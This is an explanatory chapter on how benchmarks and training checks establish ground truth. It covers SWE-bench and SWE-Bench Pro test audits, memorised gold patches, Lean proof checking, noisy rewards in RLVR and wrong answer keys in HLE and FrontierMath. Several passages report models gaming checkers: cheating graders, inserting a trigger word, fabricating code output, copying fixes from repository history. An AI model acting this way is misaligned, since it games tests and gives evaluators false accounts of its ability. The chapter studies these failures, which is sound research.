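A program can check some answers directly, by running a model's code against tests or checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. The ground truth is then a procedure, which can accept a correct answer that looks nothing like a human-written reference answer. But people still have to write the tests and the statement to be proved, and they can get either wrong.

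### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a set of programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task begins with an issue, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. A programmer had already resolved the issue with a patch (a set of changes to the code), which the project had merged into its code. This human-written patch is the gold patch.

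The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes its own patch. The grading program runs two sets of tests that the model can't see, rather than comparing its patch with the gold patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the issue is resolved. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

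Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes and kept 2,294 that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests and had at least one fail-to-pass test. It took little effort to get realistic tasks with working tests this way. But the projects' developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and a model given only the issue may fix it in another reasonable way.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, a user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The test required a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one of the three developers found a serious problem,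 and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

### Narrow and wide tests

Even this strict review missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

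In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were narrow, meaning that they required a particular implementation and rejected others that worked. One task was to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, include type information in the diagrams it draws. The gold patch added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue describing the task. A patch that draws correct diagrams with a helper called `read_types` would fail with an import error.

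In another 18.8%, the tests were wide, checking for things the description didn't ask for. In one case, a programmer working on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues with one patch. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a good model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

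### Memorised gold patches

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, which involves the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later Django release. A narrow test can therefore favour a model that has seen the answer over one that works out an equally good fix.

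OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the gold patch, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Given part of one sentence from the issue, GPT-5.2 recalled a two-line fix to Django's login code. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines in the wrong place. Its version stops the login if there is no username, before checking whether the user supplied something else, such as an email address. So even a memorised patch may not work.

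GPT-5 had the gold patches when it wrote its questions, so the questions could have revealed the answers. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how much this raised any model's score.

A model can also look up the fix while it works, because a project's stored history includes later changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes deleting all history after the issue and cutting off network access. Neither step removes what a model learned in training. Ganhotra (2026) reports in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI and Anthropic still include coding scores in their launch announcements but have added footnotes about memorisation.

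### Tests that accept incomplete patches

Tests that check too little raise scores by accepting incomplete or wrong work, whereas narrow and wide tests lower scores by rejecting correct work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for gaps in SWE-bench Verified's tests by having language models write plausible but faulty patches that passed them, and then write new tests to catch those patches. The strengthened tests rejected about one in five (2,184 of 11,041) of the patches by the 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

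In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test used a password that was already text. The new test uses other kinds of password, such as a number. Leaving out the conversion is a real weakness, but the issue asked only for a different way of passing the password, so a critic could say the new test checks for more than the issue requested. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that merely enforced the gold patch's incidental choices. If any such tests remain, fewer than one in five of the accepted patches were wrong.

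The research organisation METR used human reviewers instead. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, mixed with 47 gold patches, without being told which were which. They would have merged only 68% of the gold patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests wouldn't be merged.

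Some of the rejected patches may still have been correct, since maintainers also reject working code for poor style. The models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, also couldn't revise their work after feedback, whereas a human contributor could. In a smaller check of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, the maintainers found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This suggests that wrong rejections are rarer than OpenAI's audit of hard tasks might imply, though the sample is small.

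The two kinds of error can partly cancel out. If a model truly solves a share s of the tasks, the tests reject a share r of correct patches, and they accept a share a of incorrect ones, then

measured score = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 15% of wrong ones. A model that truly solves 60% of the tasks scores 54% from correct patches plus 6% from wrong ones, or 60%, so a tenth of its accepted patches are wrong. A model that solves 90% scores only 82.5%, and one that solves 20% scores 30%. Wrong rejections matter most for strong models and wrong acceptances for weak ones, so in this example the tests make the models look closer together than they are.

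### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

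Some faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. A model with a score of 80.3% failed 144 tasks, so if 200 are broken, it passed at least 56 of those. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little. The agent-assisted review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. On other tasks, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the fix or looked it up. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

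Outsiders can't easily work out the net effect of all this on any one model's score. OpenAI published its developers' labels for individual tasks in 2024, but Ganhotra points out that it hasn't done so for either of the 2026 audits. Other researchers therefore can't recalculate scores on only the tasks that passed.

One alternative is to write the tests after seeing the answer. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) uses an AI agent that follows experts' instructions to write tests suited to each submission. This should prevent a submission from failing just because its helper function has a different name from the one used in the tests. But the ground truth then depends partly on how the agent interprets the task, and the agent may write different tests for different submissions.

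### What a Lean check guarantees

Even good tests only try the cases that somebody thought of, while a mathematical proof has to cover every case. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the central idea as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks untrusted proofs. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

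*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that relies on a proof checker. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Since no solution was known, models trained before then couldn't have memorised one. Because Lean checks the proofs, referees don't need to read every submission, as they had to in the First Proof project.

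A separate program called Comparator guards against cheating. It requires the submission to prove exactly the stored statement, with every definition unchanged, and it allows only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom limit rules out `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap in a proof. Comparator also runs the whole proof through the kernel again, because a submission can switch off kernel checking while Lean compiles it.

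Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in. Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checks, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI expects wrong acceptances to be extremely rare and fairly easy to recognise.

Rejections are less informative, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it can write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's ordinary written proof for another Erdős problem took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof used. The benchmark's first scores, 2 of 68 for GPT-6 Astra and none for four other models, may therefore understate the models' mathematical ability. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, counting work outside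 the official runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931, shows how easily the meaning can change. It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2 and 4. Erdős conjectured that there is a single constant c > 0 such that N ≥ c × 2^n for every such set, which means N can't be much smaller than 2^n.

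Suppose someone instead writes that for every such set there is a constant c > 0 with N ≥ c × 2^n. This is trivially true, because we can choose a new c for each set, such as N ÷ 2^n. Or suppose they get the order right but forget to exclude N = 0. The empty set then has n = 0 and would need 0 ≥ c, so the conjecture is trivially false. Lean would accept a short proof of the first version and a short disproof of the second, and a benchmark that used either would count the problem as solved. (GPT-6 Astra disproved the real conjecture, though the attempt cost $405 and so didn't count towards its score.)

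Mistakes of this kind are common. Fifty of the benchmark's 68 statements come from a Google DeepMind library. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors to the library have fixed 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that an AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős Problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

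Sometimes the original problem is itself ambiguous. Problem 741 refers to "density", which has several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI system disproved part of it under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the first Lean proof for Problem 728 settled one version, but it wasn't clear whether that was the intended one.

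For FrontierMath Erdős, an AI system translated the 18 conjectures that weren't in the library, and Bloom checked each translation. When a problem was ambiguous, Bloom chose the interpretation that best captured its spirit. The ground truth for these problems therefore depends on both a machine's check of the proof and an expert's judgement that the translated statement is faithful. This is still much better than having an expert judge the whole proof, because the statement is far shorter and the expert has to approve it only once. Epoch AI said at launch that its staff weren't Lean experts and that it was looking for more reviewers.

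It also makes sense to recheck a statement after a model solves it, since a mistake could then earn undeserved credit. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, took its Lean statements from earlier work without rechecking them, and warns that some are probably wrong. But a person had reviewed all 44 conjectures that the earlier project's system solved, and found no such errors. This is fairly reassuring, because a badly stated conjecture is often easier to settle, so more likely to be solved. The review wouldn't catch a mistake that made a conjecture harder.

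Readers of a paper that comes with Lean code also have to check whether the code proves the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

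## Training on gold responses and answer keys

Developers also use references, answer keys and checkers to train models, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce reference responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses, and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as a comparison with an answer key.

### Fine-tuning on gold responses

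A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text and adjusts it to make each gold response more probable. For a prompt x and a response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training procedure reduces the loss

L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

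Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token, given the prompt and the first token. If the three tokens of a short response get probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain to write exactly that response.

That is fine for the question about Nixon, but less so for the message to the sister, where the gold response begins "Thank you". Suppose the model would open with "Thank" half the time and with "I" 30% of the time, as in "I'm so sorry, but I can't come." Each training step pushes "Thank" up and pushes every other opening down in proportion to its current probability. So it pushes down "I", which begins many good messages, much harder than a nonsense word the model would hardly ever write.

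Training on many prompts teaches the model how often the writers make a given choice. If 30% of the gold refusals include a dinner invitation and the model includes one with probability q, the average loss on that choice is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3. The model learns to include a dinner invitation in about 30% of its refusals, even if nothing in the prompt suggests that the sender wants to have dinner.

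OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT in 2022 on about 13,000 prompts with written responses. The loss on responses held back from training began to rise after one pass through the data, but people preferred the model trained for 16 passes. Predicting one writer's words is evidently a different skill from giving a good answer. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and people rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from earlier training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style and format.

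Models now write many of the references. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning responses that an earlier version of the model had written and that had passed a check, plus about 200,000 responses for other tasks. This is far cheaper than hiring writers, but any flaw in the check passes into the references. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned six models on responses of which 1.2% cheated the checker. Two of the models began cheating within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning. Keeping only the responses that had actually solved the task removed the problem.

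### When a true reference teaches false statements

Training on a gold response can make a model state more falsehoods even if everything in the response is true. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this with closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory, by varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its tendency to state falsehoods rose linearly as it learned them.

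The gold response "The clinic is closed on Sunday" is true of one particular clinic, and a general-purpose model has no way of knowing it. Fine-tuning on this response may mainly teach the model to answer such questions by confidently stating opening hours. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that gives this explanation some support, in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the same manner as the unfamiliar examples in their training data. If so, a developer could write gold responses to such questions that admit to not knowing.

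Later tests suggest that new facts also interfere with old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), researchers taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when there were many new facts of this kind. Neither fact had any basis in the model's earlier training, so a learned habit of making things up can't fully explain the mistakes. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged what it had learned about others, and mixing the old facts into the new data only partly helped.

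The Bergadena researchers reduced the damage with self-distillation, in which the model also learns from its own outputs. When the model didn't need to learn new facts, freezing some of its parameters also helped. For the clinic, it is simpler to put the opening hours in the prompt and write gold responses that use them.

### Rewards from an answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, doesn't need a written response to imitate. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The procedure then calculates an "advantage" for each response:

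advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If six of eight responses to the question about Nixon correctly give 1971 and two give 1933, the average reward is 0.75. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one gets about −1.73. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

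The model can reach 1971 in its own words and by any route, which avoids the trouble with imitating one writer. But a key for the final answer doesn't check the reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that this matters most when there are few options. If a model reasons correctly on 40% of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, it guesses correctly on 15% of all the questions, so about 27% of its rewards go to guesses.

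### Random errors and wrong keys

Checkers also make mistakes. Let r be the reward a response deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of correct responses that it rejects. A wrong response then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b, so

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × r

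Every response's expected reward includes the constant a, so subtracting the group's average removes it and leaves the correct reward multiplied by 1 − a − b. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong responses (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), the gap in expected reward between correct and wrong responses shrinks from 1 to 0.7.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes these effects in a simplified mathematical model of GRPO. If 1 − a − b is positive, training approaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect checker, but more slowly. At zero, accuracy drifts, and below zero it falls steadily. In experiments on Python programming, the effect of training changed direction at zero, as predicted. Gupta and Joshi report that the type of error also mattered. When 1 − a − b was 0.3, runs with mostly false negatives scored 16.0 and runs with mostly false positives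 scored 14.6. Both are well below the 20.8 for clean rewards, so slower training can still mean a worse model when the training budget runs out.

A wrong key is worse than a random error. Suppose the key to the Nixon question says 1933. The checker now rejects every correct response, so b = 1 for this question, and it accepts whatever share a of the wrong responses happens to say 1933. The multiplier is therefore

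1 − a − 1 = −a

which is negative whenever the model sometimes says 1933. With the same eight responses as before, the two that say 1933 now get +1.73 each and the six that say 1971 get −0.58. Random errors differ from one response to the next and tend to cancel out, but a wrong key gives the same verdict each time the question comes up.

If the key instead contained a typing error, such as 19711, the model would probably never produce it. Then a = 0, all eight rewards are zero, and the question only wastes computing time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested this difference in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) by training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 mathematics problems. They replaced some keys with either text the model was unlikely to write or wrong answers it had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and three tests of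 science and general knowledge.

| Wrong keys | Mathematics, unlikely text | Mathematics, model's own errors | Other subjects, unlikely text | Other subjects, model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

When 90% of the answer keys were replaced with the model's own errors, the model performed worse after training than before. The gap in mathematics nearly vanishes when 50% are replaced, which the simple account doesn't explain.

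Yang and colleagues also found that training on questions with correct keys improved the model's answers to questions with wrong keys, at least early in training. They used this to repair keys during training, replacing a stored key with the model's most common answer when that answer was stable and becoming more common. With half the keys wrong, this raised the mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong keys were the model's own errors, and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were the unlikely text. A wrong answer that the model gives consistently would presumably meet the same conditions and replace the key.

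### Why experiments on noisy rewards disagree

In several experiments, models tolerated a surprising amount of noise. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%.

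Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming tasks. Reversing the rewards of up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average. The 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. This noise was also mild, because reversing a whole group's rewards exactly reverses its advantages. If that happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20%, 60% of the signal remains, in the correct direction. Reversing 10% of individual responses seemed to do more harm than reversing 10% of whole groups, though there were only a few runs. The researchers also drew the errors afresh each time a task came up, so none of these runs tested the equivalent of a wrong answer key, which would repeat the same error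 every time.

The most startling result came from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change on MATH-500, where it had started at 49.4%:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct keys | 29.1 |
| Wrong keys, taken from the model's own answers | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

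A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so the ability must already have been in the model. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with useless rewards raised that share above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same rewards did little for OLMo and Llama models, or made them worse.

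Researchers do not yet know how rewards assigned at random can bring out such a habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how much each update can change the model, which can favour responses that were already likely. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

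Leaked problems can't be the full explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from random rewards on synthetic problems too. But the gains varied widely between runs. In one set of 16 runs, a version of OLMo-2 that began at 13.5% reached 80% in its best run, while the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer would need correct answers to find out which run to keep.

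Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong keys from the Qwen experiment and found that 16.4% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form of the answer. After they removed these, the model trained on wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded for format alone. The model trained on wrong keys also earned 149% more reward during training than the one trained on correct keys, presumably because repeating its own mistakes was easier than solving the problems.

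Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, which is too strong. In both studies, a model trained on wrong keys beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, though much of the gain may come from format and habits that a model can learn without keys. The studies differ mainly in whether they compare this model with the untrained one or with a model trained on correct keys, which did better. Zhu and Kang also found that with several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

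Their test with real errors is more useful to a developer. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points higher than the same models trained on the originals.

Some checker errors are worse still, because a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound working and stopped improving early. When it was "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The harm was hard to predict from the initial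 error rate, because a word that is rare at first can soon appear in almost every response. By contrast, when the checker wrongly rejected a common answer format, the models learned to avoid that format and caught up.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate, and this fits most of the results. Random errors mainly slow training, wrong answer keys that match a model's own mistakes lower its accuracy, and errors that a model can reliably trigger may ruin it. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, so today's largest models may respond differently.

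A developer who knows the error rates can correct for random noise by replacing each reward with (reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b), where a is the share of wrong answers marked right and b is the share of right answers marked wrong. On average, the result equals the deserved reward. This doesn't work for wrong answer keys, because the error depends on the question. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction and saw no consistent improvement, even when they gave it the true error rates. Correcting the keys is slower but much more dependable.

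### Rewards from the probability of the reference

Many questions have a reference answer but no reliable program for comparing responses with it. A language model can do the comparing, as in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which uses references written by experts. Another approach is to skip the comparison and measure how probable the reference becomes after the reasoning of the model being trained.

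In VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), the model writes its reasoning, and the training procedure then replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer and calculates the probability the model gives it. If the reference answer is "1971", reasoning that makes it 90% likely gets a reward of 0.9. If 1971 is the only acceptable answer, this reward equals the average the model would get from exact matching if it answered many times after the same reasoning. Like exact matching, VeriFree gives no credit for an equally good answer in other words.

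Longer references cause another problem, because one unexpected synonym can sharply lower the score. *RLPR* (2025) therefore averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them. Suppose the model gives three tokens of a reference a probability of 0.9 each and the fourth, an unexpected synonym, 0.01. Multiplying the four and taking the fourth root gives 0.29, while the average is 0.68. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions the averaged reward had an AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a model-based checker and 0.61 for fixed rules.

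Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, keep the model's own answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce the reference answer after it. If the reference is "1971" and the model answers "August 1971", the model is very likely to produce "1971" next, so its answer should earn nearly full credit.

All three methods depend on the reference being right. If the reference answer is 1933, they reward reasoning that leads to 1933, even if that is wrong. They also suit short factual answers much better than open-ended writing. For the message to the sister, a probability reward would favour whatever reasoning made the dinner invitation more likely. Developers more often use rubrics for open-ended prompts like this.

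## Wrong answer keys: how they arise, what they do to scores and how they are found

Wrong answer keys distort tests as well as training. If the stored answer to the question about Nixon is 1933, a model that correctly answers 1971 loses a mark, and a model that has memorised the key gains one. Audits have found many such errors in well-known question sets, including some of the hard ones that developers use to compare their newest models.

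### How a key goes wrong

Some wrong keys are copying mistakes. Students helped to assemble MMLU, the exam covering many school and university subjects, from free online sources. The source might give the answer to a question as B while MMLU stores C, as Gema, Leang and colleagues explain in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. These figures include badly worded questions as well as wrong keys.

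Software can introduce errors too. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a mathematics problem whose written solution gives the answer as 6. Such solutions usually show the final answer in a box, so a program copied the last boxed number into the key. Here that number was 12, an input to the formula. Qwen3-32B answered 6 in all 20 attempts and got no credit, while the smaller Qwen3-8B answered 12 every time and got full credit.

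Simple checks catch some of these mistakes. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) examined the problems that models failed most often. It tested whether reordering the stored values, flipping a sign or converting units would make them match a model's, because errors like these had forced earlier repairs to the dataset.

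Another easy check is to compare the keys for questions that appear more than once. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which draws on official exams that reuse questions from year to year, compared keys across 31,312 groups of repeated questions. Its program flagged 27 conflicts, but only two were real. In 14 cases, the extracted text left out a picture, so questions with different pictures and different answers looked identical. Nine more were differences in spacing or punctuation. The comparison can't find a mistake that examiners repeated every year.

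A correct key can also become outdated. The answer to "How many countries use the euro?" changed from 20 to 21 when Bulgaria adopted the currency on 1 January 2026. If nobody updates the key, models with recent training data lose a mark for answering 21, while older models still get the mark for answering 20. Adding a date to the question keeps the answer from changing, but this works less well in medicine, where a question about the treatment doctors recommended in 2023 tests whether a model remembers old advice. Medical keys instead need a review date and a person responsible for checking them.

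### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. Contributors had to show that leading models couldn't answer their questions. Expert reviewers then rated the questions, but didn't have to verify a contributor's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

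FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, had its agents and a team of experts check the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions against published evidence. It reported that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the stored answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, theory predicts that it is a solid, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse blamed the rule that the models had to get each question wrong, which it said encouraged trick questions like this one.

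A conflicting paper doesn't prove that a key is wrong, since papers contain mistakes too. HLE's makers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. So much of the gap between 18% and 29% depends on how many experts must disagree before a question is flagged.

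Physicists found a similar rate. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) selected the 99 of HLE's 228 physics questions that had no image, had one exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning. On close review, they judged 16 of the 99 stored answers incorrect or unphysical. With a sample this small, the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%.

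They also dropped some questions that had more than one defensible answer. One applies Basquin's law, which engineers use to predict how many cycles of stress a material survives, and requires the solver to assume a maximum number of cycles. The stored answer is based on ten million. One million is equally standard, but a model that uses it is marked wrong.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for the questions that looked repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which gave another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689 are still in the dataset but are labelled "uncertain", with a note of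 the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

The 668 figure doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of HLE's keys are wrong, because ten of the auditors' 19 error types concern only the explanation, and an uncertain answer may be correct. The change in scores suggests a lower rate. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average with the revised set, and 30 to 40 points on items whose original question or answer was faulty. If their scores barely changed on the other items, roughly a quarter of all items had a faulty question or answer. Models helped check the repairs, though, so part of the gain may come from repairs that favour the answers models tend to give.

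HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in the October edition of its index of model capabilities. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

### FrontierMath's 147 faulty problems

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mostly private test. Reviews had suggested that about one problem in twenty contained an error, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid.

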